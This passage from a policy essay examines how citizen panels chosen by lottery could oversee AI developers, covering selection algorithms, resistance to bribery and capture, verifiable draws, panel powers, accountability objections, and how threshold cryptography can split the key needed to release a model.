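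They argue that this makes bribery harder because the result is as unpredictable as possible. They do not test the claim, but the example with six volunteers supports it. Suppose a company knows how the lottery works and bribes Ana, Cleo and Eva before the draw. If the lottery chooses among four equally likely pairs, both seats go to bribed people half the time. If it chooses among all eight permitted pairs with equal probability, this happens only a quarter of the time, although each volunteer's chance of being picked is the same as before.

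The protection ends with the draw, because a company that waits until then knows whom to approach. MAXENTROPY also doesn't help much when the quotas make someone nearly certain of a seat, for example because only one volunteer comes from a region that must have a member. De Azevedo and Gölz compared all the methods on 47 real pools. Under each method, at least half of these pools included someone who was practically certain of a seat.

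Volunteers can also lie about their traits. If Ana hides her degree, she competes with Eva and Finn for the non-graduate's seat, and her chance rises from 1/4 to 1/3. If she is drawn, the panel will have two graduates while appearing to meet its quota. With several overlapping quotas, a lie can have a much larger effect. Baharav and Flanigan (2024) explain in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* that under LEXIMIN, a volunteer who guesses which traits are scarce can sometimes guarantee their own selection, because the method raises the lowest chances without limiting the highest.

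Their alternative, GOLDILOCKS, controls both ends. In its basic form it minimises

(largest chance ÷ average chance) + (average chance ÷ smallest chance)

which would equal 2 if everyone had the same chance. In seven of nine real pools, its smallest and largest chances were both within 10 percent of the best that any method could achieve. It also limits what a group of liars can gain. Leaving aside constant factors, and provided that no combination of traits in the pool is rare, c liars in a pool of n volunteers can raise one member's chance by about √c/n, while under LEXIMIN the gain can reach c/n. For 100 liars among 1,000 volunteers, these figures are 0.01 and 0.1. MAXENTROPY also resists lying as well as any method can, under somewhat different assumptions that make it hard to compare with GOLDILOCKS.

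The averages for the 47 pools show what each method gives up:

| Method | Aim | Smallest chance | Largest chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEGACY | Meet the quotas | 2.1% | 87.6% |
| LEXIMIN | Raise the smallest chance | 8.0% | 97.5% |
| GOLDILOCKS | Avoid very small and very large chances | 7.7% | 95.8% |
| MAXENTROPY | Make every permitted panel equally likely | 3.4% | 90.9% |

MAXENTROPY is less fair to the volunteers least likely to be chosen, but its panels contained about a tenth more distinct combinations of traits than LEXIMIN's. It was also more likely to represent groups whose quotas the researchers had deliberately left out. A combined method gives each volunteer the same chance of selection as LEXIMIN or GOLDILOCKS does, and makes the choice of panel as random as those chances allow. The combined method would suit an oversight body best, although it is slow and finished in time for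 only about half of the 86 pools in the full data set.

No algorithm can detect whether an answer is true. Organisers told Baharav and Flanigan that people who lie mostly act alone, and tend to claim membership of marginalised groups when this is hard to check. A quota based on attitudes to AI would be especially vulnerable to false answers, because anyone can claim to be worried or unworried about AI. Organisers can check age and address against documents, and they can ask about attitudes before telling people which groups are scarce. A company that wanted its supporters on the panel could still coach them, so an attitude quota should not be the only safeguard.

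### Dropouts

Months can pass between the draw and the first session, and some of the people chosen drop out just before it or don't show up. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) examined dropouts from 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people without stable housing and those with the least education dropped out at higher rates. Dropouts therefore tend to undo the demographic balance that the quotas achieved.

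Organisers keep alternates ready, but have to choose them before they know who will leave. Some select a complete second panel, which is expensive because alternates are usually paid too. Assos and colleagues instead use data from past assemblies to estimate each member's chance of leaving. They simulate 300 possible sets of dropouts and choose the alternates who would best restore the quotas across all of them. When the estimates were correct, having half as many alternates as panel members worked as well as picking replacements from the whole pool after members had left. On the actual dropouts from three US assemblies, where the estimates were based on little data, no method was clearly best. In two of the three, a simpler version that gave everyone the same chance of leaving did better than the version with individual estimates.

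In *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025) describe a way to choose a panel that can withstand dropouts without alternates, allowing for errors in the dropout estimates. Their method also keeps every volunteer's chance of selection close to limits set by the organisers. They found that preparing for errors much larger than the real ones usually gave worse results than preparing too little.

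The method of Assos and colleagues picks alternates without a lottery, which is a weakness for oversight. Anyone who knew the pool and the method could work out who the alternates would be, then try to win them over or press members to leave. Assos and colleagues suggest finding many sets of alternates that are nearly as good as the best one and choosing one by lot. An oversight body should do this, despite the small loss in representation.

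### Panel size and capture

Chance alone can give one side a majority on a small panel. Suppose that 30 percent of the pool favours the developer's side and that organisers draw members without an attitude quota. If the pool is large, the probability that this side gets at least m of n seats is

P = the sum, for k from m to n, of C(n, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. For a panel of 12, the probability of at least seven seats is about 3.9 percent, or one draw in 26. For a panel of 100, the probability of at least 51 seats is about 0.0009 percent, or one in 110,000.

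These figures assume that both sides are equally willing to volunteer. If the developer's supporters are 30 percent of the public but volunteer at twice the rate of everyone else, they make up 46 percent of the pool. At three times the rate, they make up 56 percent.

| How often supporters volunteer, compared with others | Share of the pool | Majority on a panel of 12 | Majority on a panel of 100 |
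|---|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 30% | 3.9% | 0.0009% |
| Twice as often | 46% | 29% | 19% |
| Three times as often | 56% | 56% | 88% |

A larger panel reflects the pool more accurately, which helps only if the pool resembles the public. In the last row, a larger panel makes capture more likely. A company that persuaded its users or employees to accept their invitations would therefore benefit from a large panel. An attitude quota that limited the company's supporters to about 30 seats in 100 would prevent this, as long as they reported their attitudes truthfully.

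A small panel could instead require a larger majority. If a decision needed eight votes out of 12, the 30 percent side would have those eight seats only 0.9 percent of the time. But it would have the five seats needed to block a decision 28 percent of the time, which matters if the developer benefits from delay. Large panels are more expensive because organisers usually pay every member, and it is difficult to run a good discussion among hundreds of people.

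The calculation is based on members' opinions before they hear any evidence, and some will change their minds. It is still a reason to avoid panels of about 12 people when a decision is worth billions of dollars to a developer.

### How outsiders can check the draw

A selection method is useful only if organisers cannot ignore it. Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia report that in 2017 and 2018 an employee recruited seven members of the Irish Citizens' Assembly through personal connections instead of following the procedure. Opponents of its recommendations then questioned whether the assembly was biased.

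Organisers can also cheat by repeating a private lottery until they like the result. With the panel of 12 and a 30 percent minority, an organiser who drew 20 panels would have a better than even chance of getting at least one where the minority held most of the seats. Each of the 20 panels would meet the quotas, so nobody could detect the cheating by looking at the chosen panel.

A public draw prevents this, and some organisers already hold one. For an assembly in Michigan, an organisation called of by for* turned LEXIMIN's result into a list of 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999. Lottery machines then drew the three digits of the winning panel in public. Volunteers could see how many panels included them and work out their chance of being selected. Someone on 80 panels, for example, had an 8 percent chance. Rounding the lottery to 1,000 panels hardly changed anyone's chance in this case.

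MAXENTROPY is less suited to such a list because it spreads the probability over far more panels than anyone could print. Organisers can instead list 10,000 randomly generated panels and draw one. de Azevedo and Gölz calculate that, for a pool of 1,000 people, each person's chance of selection from such a list will almost certainly be within 2.5 percentage points of the intended one, which is still a large error for someone whose chance should be 5 percent. Publishing the list also lets a briber see which people might serve together, so the draw should follow soon afterwards.

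The Michigan draw proved that the final choice was random. It could not prove that the volunteers on the list were genuine or that organisers had left nobody out. An AI oversight body could add a pool commitment, in four steps:

1. The organisers finalise the list of volunteers, their traits, the quotas and the numbered panels. They publish a cryptographic hash of these files, a short code that anyone can calculate from the files and that changes if someone alters them. The files include a long secret random number, so nobody can work out the volunteers' names by testing guesses against the code.
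2. They announce which future public event will supply the random number, such as a particular national lottery draw, and how its result will translate into a panel number.
3. After the event, anyone can work out which panel won.
4. An auditor bound to secrecy recalculates the code from the files, compares the pool with the records of invitations, and phones some of the volunteers and all the selected members to ask how they were recruited.

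Organisers publish the code before the random number is known because otherwise they could put a favoured panel in the winning position without the auditor noticing. The phone calls are the only step likely to catch someone like the employee in Ireland, because a commitment prevents later changes to a list but doesn't show that the list was honest. Volunteers could also receive a personal code to check that the list includes them and records their traits correctly.

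### Terms and replacement in standing panels

Most citizens' assemblies dissolve after one topic. A body that oversees AI developers would have to act repeatedly, so it would need either a standing panel or a new one for each decision. Ostbelgien, the German-speaking region of Belgium, uses both. Its standing citizens' council has 24 members, who serve for 18 months, and a third of them leave every six months. The council chooses the topics, a separate assembly drawn for each topic deliberates, and the council follows up on the results. Paris created a permanent assembly of 100 residents who serve one-year terms.

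These terms give members little time to learn about AI. At the current pace, a member would see a leading developer release about six models in a year and nine in 18 months. Ostbelgien's staggered terms help because two-thirds of the council always has at least six months' experience and can teach the newcomers.

Short terms make members less attractive to lobbyists, who would have to build new relationships every year or so. But inexperienced members rely more on the people who brief them, so a lobbyist may gain more by cultivating the permanent staff who choose the experts and write the summaries. The rules on fixed terms, shareholdings and later jobs that protect validators should therefore apply to the panel's staff too. Members also need a cooling-off period before they can work for a developer, even if they serve only once.

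Replacing the panel more often means more draws, which raises the risk of an unlucky one. If organisers drew a new panel of 12 every year from a pool with a 30 percent minority, that minority would have about a one in three chance of getting a majority of seats at least once in ten years. With 100 members, the chance would be below 0.01 percent. Each round should also begin with new invitations, since lobbyists could approach the people left over from an old pool long before the next draw.

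Ostbelgien's division of work would suit AI oversight well. A standing council could learn the procedures, decide which questions need a public judgement and check that the staff present both sides. A larger panel, drawn a few weeks before each major decision, would make the judgement. Its members would know less at the start and need several days of evidence, but a developer would have little time to find out who they were and influence them.

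## What powers a citizen panel can hold over AI

A citizen panel's power depends on the evidence it receives, the kind of answer it may give, and who has to respond. Even a panel chosen by a fair lottery can be powerless if nobody has to act on its decisions. The table lists five powers a panel could hold over AI, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Power | What the panel receives | What it returns | Who must act |
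|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | A question and briefings from the sponsor | Recommendations | Nobody; the sponsor can ignore them |
| Setting principles | A subject that needs rules | Written rules, such as what a model must refuse to do | The developer, which has to build the rules into training or policy |
| Demanding a public answer | A developer's plan or a validator's report | Questions or recommendations with a deadline | The developer or regulator, which must agree or give its reasons in public |
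| Reviewing the overseers | A complaint about an overseer, with evidence from both sides | A yes-or-no finding with reasons | The authority that supervises the overseer |
| Binding veto | A proposed decision, such as a release, with the validators' findings | Approval or refusal | The developer, which may not go ahead without approval |

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) uses a scale from 0 to 5 to rate how much power a company or government has handed over. At level 0 it decides alone, and at level 1 a panel informs its decision. At level 2 the panel writes a complete decision, such as a set of rules on how AI systems may try to persuade people. The rules take effect unless the company or government amends or rejects them by a procedure it fixed in advance. From level 3 it cannot reject rules that are lawful and technically feasible. At level 4 a binding process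 starts automatically after certain events, such as a plan to deploy a new model. At level 5 democratic bodies also decide when and how to use such processes.

The step from level 3 to level 4 matters because a developer that promises to obey its panel, but decides when to convene it, can keep that promise and still never ask the panel about anything important.

Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for a company handing power to a panel is strongest when a decision has effects that outsiders cannot easily avoid and that are large enough to justify the panel's cost. One of their examples is choosing the safety thresholds a model must meet before release. They also warn that a company could bind itself to a bad decision if the panel is unrepresentative, poorly informed or easy to manipulate.

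### What companies and governments have tried

Most public exercises on AI so far have been advisory. Meta has run some of the largest. Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries joined its first Community Forum in 2022, meeting online in small groups to discuss bullying in virtual reality, according to Hélène Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026). Meta held two more forums in 2023 and 2024 on generative AI, each with more than 1,000 participants from several countries. They discussed topics including how open chatbots should be with users and how long companies should keep data. Ovadya and colleagues, two of whom worked at Meta, place the AI forums at level 1 because the results only inform the company's policies and products.

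In 2023 OpenAI gave grants to ten teams, out of nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop ways of gathering public input on AI. Landemore, a political theorist who advised the grant programme, writes that it never led to anything close to what OpenAI's reach made possible.

Belgium's panel on AI was much smaller than Meta's forums but closer to a citizens' assembly. In early 2024, during the country's presidency of the Council of the European Union, 60 people drawn by lot spent three weekends on the subject. Their recommendations did not bind any government.

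Anthropic went furthest in turning public input into a working model. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco organisation, asked about 1,000 American adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). The rules would form a constitution, a written list of principles that a model is trained to follow.

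For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a survey company recruited 1,002 people who roughly matched the adult population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, because such participants had caused data problems in a pilot. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They had to vote on at least 30 statements before they could write one. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

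After removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything that training on a constitution could not achieve, the researchers had 275 statements left. They sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns and gave each statement s a score:

GAC(s) = the product, over all opinion groups g, of P(agree | g, s)

where P(agree | g, s) is the estimated chance that a random member of group g agrees with the statement. GAC stands for group-aware consensus. The two groups had 708 and 386 members. Suppose that 95 percent of the larger group and 40 percent of the smaller one agreed with a statement. About 76 percent of all participants would support it, but its score would be only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This meant a minimum score of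 about 0.72.

This score prevents a large group from outvoting a small one, but it leaves out the questions on which people disagree most. Anthropic gives the example of two conflicting statements that were both excluded, one putting the common good before individual rights and the other putting individual liberty before collective welfare. A list of principles can omit such a conflict, but a panel judging whether a risk is acceptable has to decide, because the developer will either release the model or hold it back.

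Huang and colleagues then trained one small model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's. The first showed less bias on nine social dimensions, such as age or religion, and did equally well in language and mathematics. This is encouraging evidence that public input need not make a model worse. But the researchers say they had no direct way to measure how closely the model followed the public's principles.

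The exercise had little effect on Anthropic's products. Ovadya and colleagues report that the company used one clause from it, on respect for disability rights, to train a released model. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution, which Landemore says a small internal team wrote with input from the model and a few outside experts. Anthropic says this constitution plays an even more central role in training than before, but the public's contribution has not grown accordingly.

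### Deliberation and online polling

These exercises used quite different methods, and having many participants does not make an exercise deliberative. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) distinguishes several ways of finding out what a group thinks. An ordinary poll collects quick opinions on fixed options. In a deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin introduced, a representative sample answers questions, studies the subject, discusses it in small groups and answers again. Polis lets participants propose their own statements but requires little or no reflection on their views.

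By these definitions, Anthropic's exercise was an inventive poll, because participants could vote on each other's ideas without having to defend their own. Meta's 2022 forum, which Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab helped run, was closer to deliberation. In 2025 Anthropic also used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users of its Claude model in 159 countries within a week. Despite its size, this survey could not represent people who do not use Claude.

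Deliberation can change opinions substantially. In 2019 Fishkin and his colleagues gathered a national sample of about 500 American voters to deliberate over a long weekend, in an event called America in One Room. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most sharply. A comparison group that stayed at home changed little, so news events are unlikely to have caused the shift. But the experiment cannot show that the new opinions were better, or that people would respond the same way to a technical dispute about AI.

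Revel and Pénigaud also discuss language models that combine thousands of free-form comments into a summary of what a group wants. They consider such summaries useful for discovering unexpected agreement but warn against using them to make binding decisions. A group has no single will for a program to find, and every method of summarising depends on its designers' choices. A binding decision about AI should therefore come from votes that people cast after hearing the evidence.

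### Why narrow questions suit random citizens

*Sortition as Anti-Corruption* (Bagg, 2024) argues that people chosen by lot are better suited to overseeing officials than to making laws. Powerful interests cannot influence who is chosen in a fair lottery. Someone who serves for a few days has no career in office to protect and little to offer a company in return for a future job. Ordinary citizens are also outside the political class, whose members can share blind spots even when their backgrounds differ. A company could still try bribes or threats, but Bagg points out that these are much easier to police than career incentives.

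A parliament chosen by lot, which some reformers want, would have the same advantages, but Bagg expects manipulation to outweigh them. Laws draw on the same limited money and attention and affect each other, so members would need years of training to form independent views. In that time they would form factions, build careers and make friends in the industry. If they served for only a short time, they would depend on the staff who trained them and framed their choices. Dividing the work by topic would not help, because someone behind the scenes would have to decide which topics mattered most.

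Bagg proposes citizen oversight juries. A jury would take days or weeks to answer a yes-or-no question about one official decision, using a standard lawmakers set in advance. Advocates for each side would present the evidence openly, so jurors would not rely on a supposedly neutral briefing. An outside group could bring a case, or every decision above a certain size could trigger one. Depending on the law, the jury could overturn the decision or send it to judges, experts or legislators for review.

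Jurors would only have to recognise a clear violation, not know what best serves the public. In Bagg's example of selling broadcasting rights, people may disagree about which kind of auction would raise the most money, but they can agree that telecommunications companies should not bribe the auctioneer.

Service would be compulsory, which would largely prevent the distortions of relying on volunteers. A government could compel people to serve, but an AI company that set up its own panel could not.

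The argument is mostly theoretical, and Bagg accepts that reformers would have to judge each design separately. Meta's Oversight Board is only a partial comparison, because its members do not represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues place its rulings on individual posts at level 4, because they bind the company, but its opinions on general policy at level 1. This shows only that a company may accept binding decisions more readily on narrow questions than on broad ones.

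### An illustration: was the validator free to publish?

This example illustrates how Bagg's reasoning might apply to AI validators, which he does not write about. Suppose a contract lets a validator publish its findings, except for information in a few listed categories. The developer removes a passage, and the validator complains that the passage fits none of those categories. A jury could decide whether the contract allowed the validator to publish it.

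The jurors would receive the contract, the validator's draft, the published report and the correspondence between the validator and the developer. Each side would have an advocate, who could question witnesses. The validator would have to show that its account was more likely than not to be true. If the jury agreed, the authority supervising the system would order the developer to restore the passage.

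A citizen panel could rule on disputed redactions. METR can publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions, but no outsider then decides who is right. Jurors could compare a developer's reasons for a redaction, such as commercial sensitivity, with the categories in the contract, without having to judge whether the validator's findings were correct.

The jury would work badly if the contract were vague. Jurors applying a category such as "anything that might help a competitor" would have to decide how much secrecy companies deserve in general. A validator also wouldn't complain about a missing finding if it had removed the finding itself to stay on good terms with the developer. To catch such cases, a random sample of reports could go to a jury automatically, and an advocate who worked for neither side could look for missing findings.

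Judging whether a model is safe enough to release is harder to fit into this form. If a model gives usable help with a cyberattack in 3 percent of attempts, a jury can decide whether that exceeds a 2 percent limit. But setting the limit means weighing the model's benefits against the harm from attacks and considering what other protections exist. That is much closer to lawmaking, and Bagg would generally leave it to elected and appointed officials.

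A jury that only applied limits would inherit any faults in them, including lax thresholds that a developer had set for itself, as the Illinois law allows. There is a good case for letting a larger citizen panel help set the limit for each class of risk. The panel would have several weeks to hear evidence, and legislators could change the result. Juries could then apply the limit to particular releases. The panel would still have the weaknesses Bagg describes, but it would meet only once every few years, and critics would have time to examine its work.

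### Proposals for oversight by lottery

Most proposals for lottery-based oversight of AI would give citizens broader tasks than Bagg recommends. The most detailed is an anonymous draft constitution for an Artificial Intelligence Regulation Authority (AIRA). It may be student work, since its references include a Yale lecture from February 2023 and web pages accessed that April. The draft describes AIRA as an established nonprofit, but there is no sign that it ever operated.

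AIRA's General Assembly would have 1,170 members, six from each of 195 countries. Recruiters would go to six randomly drawn places in each country and invite one person from each place. Members would meet in person for seven hours a day over two weeks, and then a new group would replace them. They could propose rules for AI companies and adopt them by a two-thirds vote. By the same majority, they would confirm a committee of 25 that would decide whether companies had complied and could fine them. Arbitrators would settle disputes.

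The draft gives the assembly the powers of a legislature, an executive and a court, but only over companies that agree to submit to it. It relies on the hope that companies would join to win customers' trust, and a company that expected strict rules could stay out. Parts of the draft also mention only recommending regulation, so it is unclear how far the assembly could bind even the companies that joined.

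In two weeks, members would have at most 98 hours to learn about AI, hear from experts and write rules for the world. Bagg thinks random citizens depend too much on their advisers for open-ended tasks like this, and companies would be among those nominating the experts. The assembly also would not closely reflect the world's population, because China would have the same six seats as the smallest country. Equal seats may be a fair way to protect small countries, but the draft also claims the assembly would be statistically accurate, based on a rule for samples in which everyone has an equal chance of being chosen.

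In *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, Antoine Vergne proposes several juries working in parallel. One would review safety, and others would deal with the economic transition, rights and justice, and resources that all countries share. A "meta-jury" would resolve conflicts between them, and a public record would include every hearing, vote and expert briefing. Parallel juries would spread the work and let members concentrate on one subject. But many AI decisions involve several subjects at once. If the safety jury wanted to delay a medical model and the economic jury wanted to release it, the meta-jury would make this important decision with less specialised knowledge than either jury.

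Vergne does not specify what legal power any of the juries would hold, so it could range from advice to a veto. He argues that citizens can work faster than parliaments and points to France's climate convention, where 150 people met over seven long weekends. Even that pace would be too slow to judge each new model before its release.

Other proposals would have citizen panels set principles or exert general influence. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) imagined a global assembly, preferably commissioned by the United Nations, that would draft a universal bill of rights to guide AI. Local assemblies would then turn it into policy. In 2026 Landemore proposed a faster start, in which AI models would first consult the public through AI companies' own products, followed by online discussions and then citizens' assemblies. The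 resulting global constitution would have no force in court, but she hopes it would gain influence over decades, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did.

*The Right to AI* (2025) describes levels of public control over AI, the highest of which could include citizens' assemblies that oversee the deployment and auditing of AI systems. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, argues that people chosen by lot should shape how AI develops, but says it has no active project on this.

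AIRA would have the most power of all these plans, but it has the least realistic way of obtaining it. A modest statute creating a jury to hear publication disputes would probably achieve more than a world assembly without legal authority.

### Can ordinary people judge technical questions?

*The urban right to AI* (2026), which deals with AI in public spaces, argues that residents need power over a system's objectives, its limits and the level of acceptable risk, while experts work within those decisions. It answers the common objection that panel members lack technical expertise by arguing that residents do not need to set technical parameters themselves. *The Right to AI* recommends a similar division of roles for fields such as aviation and healthcare.

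Bagg adds that claims about jurors' inability to assess expert testimony are overstated at best. The AIRA draft goes further, suggesting that a diverse group can often make up for missing expertise. That may be true when a decision depends on experience spread across society. It is much less plausible for technical questions, such as whether a test can detect a model's hidden intentions, because people who lack the relevant knowledge can't gain it by comparing their views.

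Even expert validators may disagree about whether a test measures anything useful. When they do, a panel should be able to answer that the evidence is insufficient instead of having to choose the more persuasive speaker, and the law should state in advance whether the release then waits. Otherwise, members may feel that they have to approve or condemn a model based on a guess.

### Who writes the question and picks the experts?

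A sponsor can influence a panel without interfering with the lottery. In Anthropic's exercise, the researchers chose the population, wrote 21 statements to start the voting, removed unsuitable statements and decided how many would enter the constitution. Seven of the 21 came directly from ideas in Anthropic's own constitution. Huang and colleagues think this made little difference because participants contributed so many other statements, and they published their data so others could check. But nobody outside the project could restore a statement the researchers had removed. For example, they left out a statement that AI should report illegal activity because a model could not do it.

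Bagg proposes letting opponents bring cases and present evidence. Under the AIRA draft, members could also replace a facilitator by simple majority, which is a useful safeguard. Neither measure makes the two sides equal, because a developer can afford better lawyers and more expert witnesses than most of its critics. The pooled fund that would pay validators could also pay an advocate for the opponents, as long as the developer could not choose the advocate.

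Adversarial hearings also fail if both sides overlook the same risk. A panel should therefore be able to call witnesses neither side proposed, and outside groups should be able to submit questions. The jurors could still miss risks, but they would not depend entirely on the people who developed and tested the model.

Using AI to brief the panel raises the problem again. Vergne suggests that members could use open-source language models to explain expert evidence and find counterarguments. Landemore cites an *Economist* investigation of 25 leading models, which found that their values were often more extreme than those of average survey respondents in 88 countries. If a panel on AI relied on such a model, a system like those under review would help frame the evidence against those systems. Members should at least receive the original documents and hear from the experts in person.

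### Accountability to voters

The philosopher Cristina Lafont makes a more basic objection in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2019). Voters did not choose the members of a citizen panel and cannot remove them. If the panel's decision is binding, everyone else has to defer to it without having followed the same discussion. Informing the members well does not solve this problem and may make it worse, because the more they learn, the less their views resemble those of the public they are supposed to represent. Revel and Pénigaud similarly note that a deliberative poll shows what a better-informed public might think rather than what the actual public thinks.

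The draft AIRA constitution answers the objection that voters do not elect panel members by arguing that public reasoning creates stronger accountability than elections. This is not convincing, because people who disagree with the reasons still cannot change the decision. Bagg's design offers a better answer. Voters do not elect trial jurors either, but elected legislators write the law that jurors apply and can change it afterwards. For the same reason, a jury that decides whether a developer broke a publication rule takes little power away from voters.

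Lafont's objection is much stronger against a panel that decides for itself how much risk a country should accept. Letting a legislature or an accountable minister override the panel, in public and with reasons, would answer part of this objection, but it would also give developers someone else to lobby. The alternative for now is to leave these decisions to companies, whose executives voters cannot remove. That comparison supports giving a panel some power, but not the final say on every question.

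Bagg's greatest worry about oversight juries is that each additional body able to block decisions makes reform harder and protects the status quo. For AI, the effect of a veto depends on what the panel can block. If it can block releases, a deadlock favours caution. Such a panel does not also need the power to block a regulator's order to stop, which would make a deadlock favour the developer.

### Evidence that the public cannot see

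A panel cannot judge much if developers withhold evidence because it is a trade secret or would help criminals. Vergne's public record of every hearing and expert briefing would be unsuitable for a case about biological weapons. Courts already use anonymity, media blackouts and monitoring after a trial to protect jurors from interference, and Bagg expects similar measures to work for oversight juries. Members could also sign confidentiality agreements, with penalties for breaking them.

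Citizen panels would not always need to see the most dangerous material. To decide whether a 3 percent success rate for an attack is tolerable, a panel needs to know how testers obtained the figure, how much harm the attack could cause and how uncertain both estimates are, but it does not need the instructions for the attack. However, a jury deciding whether a developer was entitled to remove a passage has to read that passage, because relying on the developer's summary would settle the dispute in the developer's favour.

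Even when secrecy is necessary, it makes a panel's decisions harder to check. Ovadya and colleagues want outsiders to be able to understand and verify both the process and the reasons for a decision. A panel that hears confidential evidence should therefore publish the question, the vote, the kinds of evidence it saw and as much of its reasoning as possible. An auditor with access to the full record could check that the public version was accurate.

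Smaller panels also suit confidential cases, because 25 people are less likely to leak a secret than 100. One side is more likely to dominate a small panel by chance, but compulsory service would reduce the danger by preventing the developer's supporters from volunteering in large numbers. If those supporters made up 30 percent of the public, they would hold a majority on a compulsory jury of 25 about 1.7 percent of the time.

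## How a key is divided among several holders

A citizen panel's vote against a release cannot stop it if one employee can still carry it out alone. Dividing the cryptographic key needed for the release means that several people must take part. The mathematics for dividing a key dates from 1979. The best-known working example is the internet's address system, which has used shared control of a key since 2010.

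### Encryption keys and signing keys

An encryption key is a very long number that a program combines with a file, such as a model's weights, to produce a scrambled version. Only someone with the decryption key, which is often the same number, can restore the original. If every copy of the decryption key is lost, the scrambled file is useless. If the key leaks, anyone who already has a copy of the scrambled file can read it, even if the key is later changed.

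A signing key is used to prove approval, not to hide information. It has two parts, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. The owner uses the private key to calculate a signature from a message. Anyone can then use the public key to check that the signature matches the private key and that nobody has altered the message. Engineers can therefore build a machine that obeys only signed instructions. The loss or theft of a signing key is easier to recover from than that of an encryption key, because the owner can create a new pair and tell everyone to reject the old one. But instructions that a thief has already signed may have taken effect by then.

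### Shamir's secret sharing

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary locks, every group of five needs its own lock that none of them can open but each of the other six can. That takes 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

Shamir replaced the locks with a curve. Two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola. In general, k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1. To share a secret number s so that any k holders can recover it, a dealer chooses the other coefficients at random:

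f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹

Holder 1 receives f(1), holder 2 receives f(2), and so on. Any k holders can work out the curve from their points and read off its value at zero, which is the secret.

In a 3-of-5 example, the secret is 5 and the polynomial is f(x) = 5 + 3x + x². All arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. For instance, f(3) is 23, which leaves 6. The five shares, f(1) to f(5), are 9, 15, 6, 16 and 11.

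Holders 1, 3 and 5 can recover the secret by multiplying each share by a weight and adding the results. Holder i's weight is the product of j/(j − i) over the other two participants j:

- Holder 1: 3/2 × 5/4 = 15/8, which is 4 modulo 17
- Holder 3: 1/(−2) × 5/2 = −5/4, which is 3 modulo 17
- Holder 5: 1/(−4) × 3/(−2) = 3/8, which is 11 modulo 17.

Dividing by 8 modulo 17 means multiplying by 15, because 8 × 15 = 120 leaves a remainder of 1. The fraction 15/8 therefore becomes 15 × 15 = 225, which leaves 4. The secret is

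4 × 9 + 3 × 6 + 11 × 11 = 175 = 10 × 17 + 5

so the remainder is 5, as it should be.

Two holders cannot learn anything about the secret from their shares. If holders 1 and 3 pool theirs, they know that the secret is 54 + 11y modulo 17, where y is holder 5's share. But y could be any of 17 numbers, and each gives a different secret: if y is 11 the secret is 5, and if y is 9 it is 0. Because the dealer chose the coefficients at random, all 17 answers are equally likely, and a faster computer would not help. Real systems use a prime far larger than 17, so that nobody can find the secret by guessing.

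The proof covers only people who hold shares. The dealer knows the whole secret, so a developer that created a key, handed out shares and kept a copy could still use the key without the holders. The scheme also assumes that holders tell the truth about their shares. Tompa and Woll's *How to Share a Secret with Cheaters* shows that the scheme is not secure against holders who lie, and that a small change fixes this. In the example, holder 5, whose share is 11, could claim that it is 12, and the group would calculate the secret as 16. Holder 5, knowing that the lie added 11 to the answer, could subtract 11 and be the only one to learn that the secret is 5.

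### Where the whole key exists

Shamir's example is a company that signs its cheques by machine. Any three executives can authorise a cheque by inserting cards that hold their shares of the signing key. The machine rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. It contains nothing secret between cheques, but someone who had tampered with it could save a copy of the complete key during signing and then sign cheques without the executives. The signature is the same whichever three took part, so the company needs a separate log or a camera to know who approved each cheque.

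Separate signatures replace the shared key. Each of the five holders has a complete signing key, and the machine obeys an instruction only if it carries valid signatures from at least three of them. Someone who steals one key gains one approval. The signatures also form a permanent record of who agreed, which a holder would find hard to deny later. The weak point is the machine's list of accepted keys, because anyone who can edit the list can add three keys of their own. Signatures cannot decrypt a file, so some device still has to store the decryption key and release it when enough people have signed.

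With threshold signatures, the holders produce one ordinary signature without ever assembling the key. Each holder's device uses its share to calculate a partial signature, and only the partial signatures leave the devices. In a toy version with the same numbers, the signature is the message times the key, so the correct signature on the message 2 is 10. Working modulo 17, holder 1 sends 2 × 4 × 9 = 4, holder 3 sends 2 × 3 × 6 = 2, and holder 5 sends 2 × 11 × 11 = 4. These add up to 10, although nobody has calculated the key. Anyone could work backwards from a partial signature to a share in this toy version, but real schemes use operations that nobody can feasibly reverse. The holders can also create their shares jointly, so that no dealer ever knows the key. Similar methods exist for decryption.

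With threshold signatures, no single machine ever contains the key, so a thief would have to break into three devices. But the software is more complicated, and the final signature usually doesn't show who took part, so an oversight body would also want each holder to sign an entry in a public log. For a plain approval, where there is nothing to decrypt, separate signatures are simpler and leave a better record of who took part.

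### Choosing the threshold

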